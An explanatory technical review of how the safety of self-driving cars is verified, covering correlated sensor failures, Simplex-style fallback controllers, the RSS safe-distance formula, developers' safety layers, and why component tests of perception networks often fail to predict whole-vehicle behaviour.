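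In the second study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It gets its position from satellite signals and from a system that combines a camera with motion sensors. Manufacturers' guarantees and proofs covered 53% of the scenes. After 8 hours, the lower limit was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence.

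The drone never failed in either set of tests, so the gain came from the number of scenes. With no failures in n scenes, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at this confidence is about 6.9/n. This gives 0.39% for the baseline's 1,752 scenes and 0.19% for the combined method's 3,718, which include those the proof covered. The proof therefore lowered the bound by as much as about 2,000 extra failure-free simulations would have.

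Writing proofs used to be most of the work in such a method. The researchers spent significant time writing those for the braking system by hand. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Each statement to be proved is generated from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot produce a false proof. The check would still miss a wrong assumption in a contract.

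### When sensors fail together

The median argument invites a tempting calculation. Suppose each of three sensors gives a wrong distance in 1 of 1,000 approaches, and the median may be wrong if at least two fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.001,

or about 3 in a million. The car would then be over 300 times as reliable as any one of its sensors.

Reliability engineers usually describe shared failures with the beta factor, the proportion of each component's failures that come from an event that disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher ones when components share their environment, design or maintenance. With a beta factor β, the probability that at least two of the three sensors fail is approximately

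βp + 3((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures common to all three sensors | Probability that at least two fail |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in a million |
| 1% | 13 in a million |
| 10% | 102 in a million, or about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 501 in a million, or about 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, those shared failures account for nearly the whole result, so making the sensors' separate failures rarer would hardly help. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the same decomposition for three AI agents that vote on an answer, and adds that the system can never be more reliable than the component that counts the votes. In the car, the corresponding component is the program that calculates the median.

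Cameras, lidars and radars measure in different ways, so many of their failures should occur separately. But they may share a power supply, a clock or a software update, and a minor collision can knock all of them out of alignment. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They found that earlier work had considered combined faults only marginally. Their free toolkit adds 94 kinds of fault, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Engineers could use it to test how a perception system responds when several sensors degrade at once, but not to estimate how often this happens on the road.

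For neural networks that do the same task, the evidence is discouraging. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise letters and everyday objects. If each network fails with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p².

The measured correlations were between 0.57 and 0.74, even when the networks had different training images, structures and starting values. If each network fails with probability p = 0.001 and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.6, both fail in about 6 of 10,000 cases, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. Separate training images reduced the correlation most. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce it to zero, but made each network less accurate. These were toy tasks,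 so the figures may not apply to a camera and a radar.

Showing that the correlation between two networks' failures is low enough can take almost as much data as testing the pair directly. Suppose the target is one joint failure in a million cases. A direct test needs about 3 million cases without a joint failure. If the networks were known to be independent, it would be enough to show that each fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, which would take a few thousand cases. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming a correlation below 0.001 takes about 2.7 million cases.

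Without evidence about how component failures are related, engineers can guarantee very little about the failure rate of the whole. Three sensors could each fail in 1 of 1,000 approaches, with every failure coinciding with a failure of exactly one other sensor. At least two would then fail in 1.5 of 1,000 approaches, and the median of the three readings would be less reliable than a single sensor.

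The rule p₁ + p₂ − 1 has no such weakness, because it concerns components that must all work. If darkness causes both a network error and a late brake response on the same approach, the car fails once instead of on two separate approaches. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) states more generally that when failures tend to occur together, the risk is lower if any single failure is enough to cause harm and higher if the system relies on a backup. In its numerical example, the same correlation made it 15% less likely than under independence that at least one component would fail, but 6.7 times as likely that both would.

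Vin and colleagues do not multiply the sensors' failure rates. Their proof uses only scenes in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply, and their tests run all the sensors together. But each simulated sensor has its own source of error, so the tests can reveal a shared failure only if someone has added it to the simulator.

Perception and planning can also depend on each other, since a planner is more likely to make a mistake when it receives a late or wrong detection. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes this by giving the driving policy a separate failure rate for each case. If perception fails with probability q, and the policy fails with probability a after a correct detection and b after a perception failure, the total is

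(1 − q)a + qb.

With q = 1%, a = 0.1% and b = 5%, the policy fails in about 0.15% of hazardous situations, and two-thirds of those failures follow a correct detection. The study's simulations gave a similar result because perception failures were rare. Improving the network further would do little to reduce such a car's failures.

### Checking the rates in service

All these calculations use rates from test data, and the rates may change when the car enters a new city. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts that engineers update from observations in the field. Each contract has separate guarantees for different driving situations, and gives an estimated probability and how much evidence supports it. When the situation is uncertain, an observation counts partly towards each possible one. A perception component's guarantee could then serve as evidence for the planner's assumption, but the study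 evaluates only individual components and leaves their combination to future work.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* checks a complete model against data from a new environment. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, the researchers start with a range for each error rate. They collect new data and calculate, for every state, the probability that the true rates in the new environment lie within those ranges. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the true rates, but they weaken the safety guarantee because the verification program must assume the worst values in them.

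The main experiment uses a simulated vehicle that steers towards a target whose position it can only estimate. In four data sets from the original environment, the typical probability of a match was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, that probability rounded to zero at four decimal places, and the vehicle reached its target in no more than about half the runs. The check clearly separated the two groups, but the researchers left out smaller shifts, for which they could not establish whether the model still applied. Gradual change of this kind may be the more common problem for a car.

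They used the median over all states as the typical probability because some states had too little data for a reliable result. For an emergency brake, the median could hide the states that matter most. The error rates might match in most distance bands but be far too low between 43 and 50 m, where the car has to start braking, and the median would barely change.

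## Conventional safety checks around learned driving functions

To calculate how often a whole car fails, engineers need a specification of its learned component and failure rates that still apply in a new city. One design is meant to avoid needing either. The learned component proposes an action, and a conventional component passes it on, restricts it or replaces it. If the conventional component can keep the car safe whatever the learned component proposes, engineers do not need to know how good the proposals are.

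### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the classic version of this design, began as a way to update industrial software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated programs because a faulty update could halt production. Running three copies of a program and following the majority does not solve this problem. If engineers update one copy, the two old copies outvote it. If they update two, the new copies outvote the old one even when the new version has a bug.

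Simplex divides the work between three programs:

- The *untrusted controller* performs well, but nobody has verified it. In a car, it could be a learned planner.
- The *fallback controller* is simple, and engineers have verified it. It could be a program that brakes hard and stays in its lane.
- The *switching rule* decides at regular intervals which of the two controls the car. Engineers have to verify this program too.

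*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system that combines a learned driving function and a conventional safety check to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program, but a faster one is too complicated to verify. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

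A driving command is harder to check than a list, because no program can tell whether a request to brake gently is the right one. In Sha's approach, the command need not be right, as long as the fallback could still take over safely afterwards. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

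### When the switch has to happen

A state of the car is recoverable if the fallback, taking over at that moment, can keep the car safe from then on. Write R for the set of all recoverable states. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the condition under which the switch comes early enough: the fallback must take over if the system could leave R before the next decision. The untrusted controller may therefore stay in control in state x only if

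Reach(x, η) ⊆ R,

where η is the time between decisions and Reach(x, η) contains every state that the car could reach in that time, whatever the untrusted controller does. If the car starts in R, the untrusted controller cannot take it out of R before the next decision, and the fallback never takes it out. By induction the car stays in R for the whole journey.

In the emergency-braking example, suppose the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s and keeps the 2 m margin, the switching rule receives the true distance and speed every 0.1 s, and the learned planner can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the fallback needs 39.3 m. Before the next decision, the planner could bring the car 2 m closer and raise its speed to 20.2 m/s, from which the fallback needs 40 m. The fallback must therefore take over at any distance below about 42.1 m. If the switching threshold were 39.3 m, the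 car could end up 2.7 m short of the distance it needs, which is more than the 2 m margin.

Switching back to the untrusted controller needs a stricter condition, or control would pass back and forth several times a second. Mehmood and colleagues switch back only when the system is guaranteed to stay in R for several more periods.

The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a recoverable state (one in R), and traffic can suddenly take it out of R. If a child runs out from between parked cars 15 m ahead, no switching rule can stop a car travelling at 20 m/s in time. The only remedy is to classify that speed as unrecoverable wherever somebody could be hidden, so that the fallback slows the car before anyone appears. R then depends on an assumption about who may be behind the parked cars.

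Working out R is the hard part of the design. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, explain that overestimating R is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the fallback take over unnecessarily. They calculate recoverable regions for several fallback controllers in advance and select among them during operation, based on the conditions. On a small wheeled robot, the method protected a path-following controller trained by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

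Other designs do more of the calculation while the vehicle is driving. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the system computes where the vehicle could be over the next moments, and switches to the fallback controller if that region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. The system therefore doesn't have to allow for situations that are not present, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the calculation may not finish in time on a small computer. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the fallback controller does not need to be verified. The system keeps computing complete safe trajectories, stores the latest one, and follows it if no new one is available.

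The conventional part can also restrict an action instead of replacing it. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the proposed action safe. According to Jäger and colleagues, the filter can switch on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out the brakes and steering, and its calculation sometimes has no solution. The system can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger grows. Blending is difficult to prove safe because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the car straight into it.

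### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

When the obstacle is another moving car, R depends on what that car may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of assumptions for this case called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it.

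The first of its five rules is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)},

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car,
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time,
- a_max,accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time,
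- a_min,brake is the least it must brake afterwards, and
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking that the rear car expects of the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while it responds, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The result is

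10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m,

or about two seconds of driving.

Once the distance is unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response" from the rear car, which must start braking within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other head-on. It treats the two cases separately, assuming that a car changes direction only after stopping.

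RSS fits easily into Simplex. R contains the states in which the gap is at least d_min, and the formula already allows for a learned planner that accelerates as much as it can before the fallback acts. The response time ρ must include the interval between decisions and the delays in computing and braking. With several cars nearby, the system can apply the rule to each one separately and use the strictest limit. The emergency-braking distance is a special case of the formula. With a stationary obstacle, no acceleration, and braking at 6 m/s², the formula gives 43.3 m, and the example adds a 2 m margin.

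The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking figures. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises from 40.4 m to 45.4 m. A rear car that follows at 40.4 m, accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s² would then hit the front car at about 6 m/s. Assuming harder braking by the front car makes such collisions rarer but lengthens the required gap. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need to stay 65.4 m behind, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the figures, because each one is an assumption that drivers are allowed to make about each other.

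The formula's proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking, and the formula can give too short a distance when this is false. With 8 m/s² for the rear car and 4 m/s² for the front car, for example, it gives a safe distance of zero. The rear car needs almost 2 m, because it closes in on the front car before its own brakes take effect.

### What the check still depends on

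RSS and the switching condition are both defined using the true distance and speed, but a car has only estimates. Sha and colleagues assumed that a controller can observe the state of the machine it controls. This is reasonable for the inverted pendulum on which they demonstrated Simplex, since a sensor can measure its angle. In traffic, the state includes every nearby road user, and the estimates usually come from a neural network. If the network fails to detect a stopped lorry, the switching rule operates as if the road were empty and leaves the planner in control.

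A safety check that uses the planner's perception removes the need to specify the planner, but the network that finds obstacles still needs a specification. In the cruise-control simulations by Miao and colleagues, a verified fallback that received the same wrong estimates would probably not have prevented the unsafe runs.

The check can allow for errors of a known size, as Scarbro and colleagues do by permitting only actions that are safe for every position in a predicted set. Even with perfect perception, such a check can leave the vehicle stuck, with no permitted action. Older versions always permitted the least dangerous action, so they never got stuck, but that action could still be very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues apply one limit to every action instead. If the limit on risk is λ and the vehicle never gets stuck, they prove that the risk over n steps with perfect perception is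 at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, the bound reaches 9.5% after ten seconds. A car would therefore need a far smaller λ, which would rule out more actions. Scarbro and colleagues consider it reasonable for a stuck system to abort or return to manual control, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel and may not be able to stop safely where it is.

A check with its own sensors avoids the shared error, but engineers have to specify those sensors. For a radar that triggers the fallback, they need its range, largest error and delay, how often it misses an obstacle, and how often it reports one that is not there. This is easier than specifying a camera network, but if the radar specification covers only solid, stationary obstacles, engineers cannot use it to determine whether the fallback will stop for a pedestrian.

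Mobileye's version of this idea has three parts. A primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane is, a guardian checks whether the prediction is valid, and a fallback system supplies another if it is not. Mobileye states in an investor presentation that if each part fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with probability of order ε². The calculation is the same as for the median of three sensors, but the arrangement also works for questions with no simple majority, such as the position of a lane. Like the median, it is vulnerable to shared failures. If each part fails once in 1,000 cases and the guardian misses one in ten of the primary's mistakes because both use the same camera, those missed mistakes alone cause about 100 failures per million cases.

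The check also depends on the computer that runs it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the untrusted controller, and that the car is safe only if the fallback and the switching rule run correctly. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Without these protections, a neural network that uses too much processor time could keep the check from running, even if it never outputs a dangerous action.

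### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping the car is not always a safe fallback. Suppose the fallback brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, while another car follows 20 m behind and both are travelling at 20 m/s. If the driver behind takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they need a gap of 28.3 m to avoid a collision, so they hit the car. Under RSS, the following driver is at fault for driving too close, but that does not protect the passengers.

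If the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², a gap of 6 m is enough for the same driver. But the car then needs 50 m to stop instead of 25 m, so the check has to detect real obstacles much earlier. Engineers could use gentle braking for distant or doubtful obstacles and full braking only for close ones, as long as the proof covers both.

Adding sensors does not remove this conflict. At the CES trade show in 2025, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, considered a car that brakes on a signal from any one of its camera, radar or lidar. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that this would make unnecessary braking three times as likely. The check's specification therefore needs a limit on false alarms, just as the network's does.

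Conventional checks also cannot express some dangers. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, with enough free space to drive past. The gap satisfies every rule about distance and braking, yet a sensible driver would turn round or take another route. Waymo uses a large vision-language model, which combines images with general knowledge, to recognise such situations. An engineer could add a rule for burning vehicles, but the system would still have to recognise the fire to apply it.

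### Networks trained end to end

In a modular driving stack, a check can at least compare the planned path with a list of obstacles. A network trained end to end may not produce such a list. Without one, engineers have no internal interface at which to write a contract, and they cannot calculate which errors in a distance estimate the rest of the car can tolerate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks.

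When the planner is itself learned, engineers can still write a contract for the behaviour of the whole car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is suitable because it does not depend on how the car makes its decisions. An independent measuring system could record the gap to the car in front and check that the car brakes in time whenever the gap becomes unsafe. The contract clearly defines a violation, but engineers have to gather evidence by driving or simulating the complete car. They can't reuse an earlier proof about the planner after retraining, because retraining changes the planner too.

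Another approach is to make the network produce extra outputs that people or programs can examine, such as the objects and road elements that Waymo's model outputs. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for many carmakers, has a driving model called Alpamayo 2 Super that produces a planned path and a reasoning trace, a text that gives reasons for the decision. NVIDIA says the trace helps engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

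Outputs such as object lists and reasoning traces may not reflect what determines the car's path. In Waymo's design, the part that generates the path receives both the objects and embeddings, which are the network's numerical summaries of the scene, so the path can depend on information missing from the object list. A reasoning trace could likewise mention a pedestrian when the network braked because of a shadow.

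If a conventional program rejects any path that passes through an object on the network's list, the list only has to be correct, whether or not the network used it to choose the path. But if engineers argue that the car is safe because its object list is accurate, they also have to show that the path follows from the list. Similarly, if they use a reasoning trace to explain a crash, they have to show that the car's actions followed from the trace. If the trace says the car braked for a pedestrian, they could test this by removing the pedestrian from the image and running the network again. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was probably not the reason.

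An outer check can be used with either kind of network, but it needs its own information about obstacles. If that information comes from extra outputs of the driving network, an object the network misses may be left out of both the path planning and the check.

### How developers combine the two

Several developers now put another layer around a learned driver, according to their own documents from 2025 and 2026. The layers differ in how much of them is conventional. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) and NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system (2025) describe two of the designs in the table.

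| Developer | Learned driver | What surrounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A few large models, trained jointly, that output objects, road layout and a path | A separate "AI-based" layer that checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws |
| Mobileye | Separate models for sensing, planning and acting | RSS, which is not learned, and several independent kinds of sensor |
| NVIDIA | One end-to-end model | Safety guardrails and a modular stack that can supply a fallback plan |
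| Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, according to Axios | One end-to-end network each | Axios mentions no separate layer |

Waymo's layer is the hardest to classify. In August 2026 Waymo described it as an independent "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. But the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, so a verifier can't treat all of it as a conventional component, although the physical limits inside it may be conventional. Its independence is also uncertain, because in December 2025 Waymo wrote that its main model generates "signals for trajectory validation" along with the path itself. If the layer relies on these signals, the same error can affect both the driver and the check.

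NVIDIA's design is closer to Simplex. Its product brief shows an end-to-end model and a modular stack side by side, and the car follows either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan from the modular stack. In remarks quoted by TechInformed, Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said that an evaluator switches control to a simpler system when the car is "not very confident" in a situation.

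Switching on a network's confidence differs from switching in Simplex, which depends on whether the fallback could still prevent a collision. A network can have high confidence that the road is clear when there is an obstacle on it. Its confidence can also drop too late, for example when the obstacle is 30 m away and the car needs 45 m to stop. A confidence-based switch could serve as an early warning, but the proof also needs a switch based on the car's state. NVIDIA's rule-based functions, which include automatic emergency braking, could provide the state-based switch.

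NVIDIA also addresses Sha's requirements for the computer. It says that its Halos operating system isolates safety-critical functions so that faults elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle's controls, and that the system's scheduler gives predictable timing. The operating system's certification to ASIL D, the highest integrity level of ISO 26262, is evidence about the platform, but it does not show that the fallback will recognise a pedestrian or that the switch will happen in time.

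Mobileye keeps perception and decisions separate throughout. Its engineers can state the RSS rules without training data and check them separately. The company is nevertheless adding more learned reasoning above these rules. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a new layer will handle slower judgements about context, apart from the fast, safety-critical decisions. This division makes verification easier, provided that the slow layer's output is only advisory and the fast layer can reject it.

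### Modular or end to end?

The argument for modular design is that engineers can specify, debug and replace its parts one at a time. Mobileye adds that basic safety principles do not have to be learned, and that writing them explicitly keeps the system stable and makes it easier to interpret.

One argument for end-to-end design is that interfaces between components can leave out useful information. A list of positions and speeds, for example, won't show that a pedestrian is looking at a phone unless someone designed it to. An end-to-end network can use any detail that helps it drive, and training adjusts all its parts towards the same goal. Waymo's history partly supports this argument. The company began with specialised models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, but now says that such a system becomes unmaintainable at scale and that large models should learn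 from data which details matter.

Waymo still rejects a pure end-to-end design. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried such systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo's claim deserves serious attention because its cars have driven over 200 million driverless miles. But the company gives no figures for the systems it rejected, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its own head start. Better networks could still make a pure end-to-end design safe enough.

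Several developers are settling on a mix of learned and conventional components. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) recommends a "structured middle path" that combines learning from large amounts of data with interpretable parts. Mobileye uses the same name for its design, but a verifier needs to know more than the name. For example, two cars can both have a learned driver and a safety layer, but only one car's safety layer may have its own sensors.

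The difference matters when a developer retrains the network. If the check has its own sensors and processor time and a verified fallback, the proof about the check remains valid whatever the new network proposes. If the check reads the object list from the retrained network, the developer has to test that list again before relying on the proof.

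## What component tests show about the whole vehicle

Developers usually test a retrained network on recorded images first, because such tests are fast and repeatable. Several research groups have tested components both alone and inside a complete car, mostly in simulation, and the two results often differ. Sometimes the rest of the car compensates for errors that looked serious in the component test. In other cases, each component passes its own test, but the car leaves its lane or brakes for something that is not in its way.

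### Errors that the rest of the car absorbs

A pattern stuck to a stop sign can prevent a detector from recognising the sign. Early studies of such attacks counted the camera images in which the detector missed the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether the car would also drive over the stop line.

Researchers filmed altered stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m away and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then removed the sign from the detector's output at the same rates. The rest of the simulated car was conventional, with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, and a PID controller. The most effective attack made the detector it targeted miss the sign in 71% of images on average. Yet at 25 to 35 mph, whenever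 the car stopped correctly for an unaltered sign, no attack made it cross the stop line.

The 71% overstates the attack's effect, because the same detector never recognised an unaltered sign more than 20 m away. Its miss rate without any attack, averaged the same way, was 66%. Distant misses matter little to a car that can stop from 30 mph in about 15 m. Under one of the other attacks, the detector still recognised the sign in 90% of images taken between 15 and 20 m away. That was enough for the tracker to keep the sign, because it drops an object only after several misses in a row.

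Whether the detector's misses lead to a violation depends on settings outside the network. At 35 mph, one attack never caused a violation when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack caused a violation in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware. The detector's miss rates were the same in all these runs, so no one could have predicted the difference by testing the detector alone.

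The researchers then designed an attack against the whole car instead of the detector. For one detector, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, while violations at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100% of runs. They also repeated the original experiment with a pedestrian whose T-shirt carried a published attack pattern. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and in at least 60% at 35 mph. Evidence that a stack can compensate for missed signs therefore doesn't show that it will compensate for missed pedestrians.

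Each result comes from ten runs. Even with no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The simulator also removed the sign from randomly chosen images, whereas real misses tend to persist from one image to the next, so the experiment probably underestimates how often a tracker would lose a sign.

Much of this absorption happens in ordinary code. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, examined version 5.0 of Apollo and found 28 learned models in about 621,000 lines of code. To read a traffic light, Apollo looks up its position on a map, and one network finds it in the camera image. Another network, chosen according to the light's shape, then estimates the probability of each colour. If no probability exceeds 0.5, the code records the colour as unknown. Apollo also filters or corrects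 the networks' outputs using earlier results, such as the colour a second ago.

The threshold and the correction rule affect whether the car stops at a red light, but a test of either network would not cover them. Errors can also pass from the first network to the second. If the first marks the wrong light, the second may correctly identify the colour of a light that applies to another lane. Peng and colleagues found that Apollo's tests were generally inadequate and that earlier research had tested the models only one at a time. Apollo has changed since 2020, and some developers now use a few large models instead of many small ones, so the count of 28 is mainly of historical interest.

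### Cars that remember a sign

Commercial cars can also compensate for missed signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of four popular car models by a team that included everyone from the stop-sign study. The team tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs with attacks from earlier papers, in 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The earlier papers had reported an average success rate of 52% on research models that the attacks were not designed for.

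The researchers suspected that the cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

This kind of memory protects against missed signs but makes the car more likely to accept false ones. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and component tests show that an attack succeeds at each with a probability of 50%, whether it hides a real sign or creates a false one. Hiding a real sign requires all ten attempts to succeed, which happens in about 1 of 1,000 approaches. Getting the car to accept a false sign requires only one success, which happens in about 999 of 1,000.

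But memory does not fully explain the results. Both successful attacks were against a car with sign memory, yet no attack succeeded against the one model without it. The commercial detectors may differ from the research models. The tests were also limited to three runs per combination, at 5 mph in sunny weather. The researchers judged success by the sign on the driver's display and did not test whether a car would brake.

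### Acceptable components that fail together

Small errors can also add up once a network controls the car. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested three networks that steer a simulated car from camera images, using 90 scenarios for each. In the offline test, each network received recorded images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, each network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre.

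| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline, failed in closed loop | Failed offline, passed in closed loop | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The networks passed 194 scenarios offline but failed 150 of them (77%) in closed loop. In one of the failed scenarios, the steering error was always below 1°, but the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

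The researchers set the limit at 2.5° because a car travelling at 30 km/h in a direction that is 2.5° wrong is 1 m off course after 2.7 seconds, which they took as the time a driver needs to react. With a 1° error, the car takes about 7 seconds to drift that far. If nobody intervenes and the network does not correct the car's course, the smaller error only delays the failure. Tests on recorded images cannot show whether the network would make that correction, because they leave out the feedback from its own steering.

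Ul Haq and colleagues hoped to save simulation time by finding conditions in which the offline test was sufficient. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, no rule they found could predict whether the two tests would agree with more than 71% accuracy. The networks came from a 2016 competition and drove poorly, failing 224 of the 270 closed-loop scenarios, so the 77% should not be applied to current systems. More generally, the offline test gave little indication of how poorly the networks drove.

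Earlier work had found the same problem. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared networks by the squared difference between their commands and an expert's. The network with the best score also drove best in only 6 of 12 comparisons. With a better offline measure, this rose to 10.

### Closed-loop benchmarks in 2026

Current driving networks show a similar gap on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes and 44 kinds of difficult situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for 15 systems, the best of which completed about 71% of the routes without an infraction. Because the benchmark concentrates on difficult situations, the remaining 29% is weak evidence of how often such a system would fail on ordinary roads.

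The Bosch researchers also compared these results with open-loop scores, which rate a planned path without letting the car's actions affect what happens next. Of seven systems, UniAD planned the paths closest to the reference paths, but it completed fewer than 10% of routes without an infraction. Hydra-NeXt's paths were further from the reference paths, and it completed 48% of routes without an infraction. Across all seven systems, distance from the reference path did not correlate significantly with driving score.

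A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, predicts closed-loop results better because it penalises collisions and leaving the road. Its ranking of eight systems was close to their closed-loop ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. SafeDrive was among the exceptions. It had the best collision score of the eight but came only fifth in closed loop on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. The researchers attribute the difference to SafeDrive's caution. Eight systems are a small sample, and their scores come from different papers.

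*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives reasons for such disagreements besides the missing feedback. Open-loop scores can penalise a valid path that differs from the expert driver's, and closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the controller that follows the path.

### When better perception makes braking worse

Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured what happens to a car's decision when its detector improves. They ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution versions of each image and passed both results to the same braking controller, which could keep the car's speed, slow the car or brake hard. A loss function penalised too little braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command.

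In the main test on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the higher resolution changed the decision's loss in only 273 of 3,376 images. In the other images, the loss stayed the same even where the two sets of detections differed. Across several datasets, controllers and planners, the higher resolution made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it changed the loss.

In one example, the detector missed a bus at low resolution and found it at high resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the program that estimated its position placed it inside, so the controller braked hard once the bus was detected. At low resolution, the missed detection had hidden the error in the position estimate.

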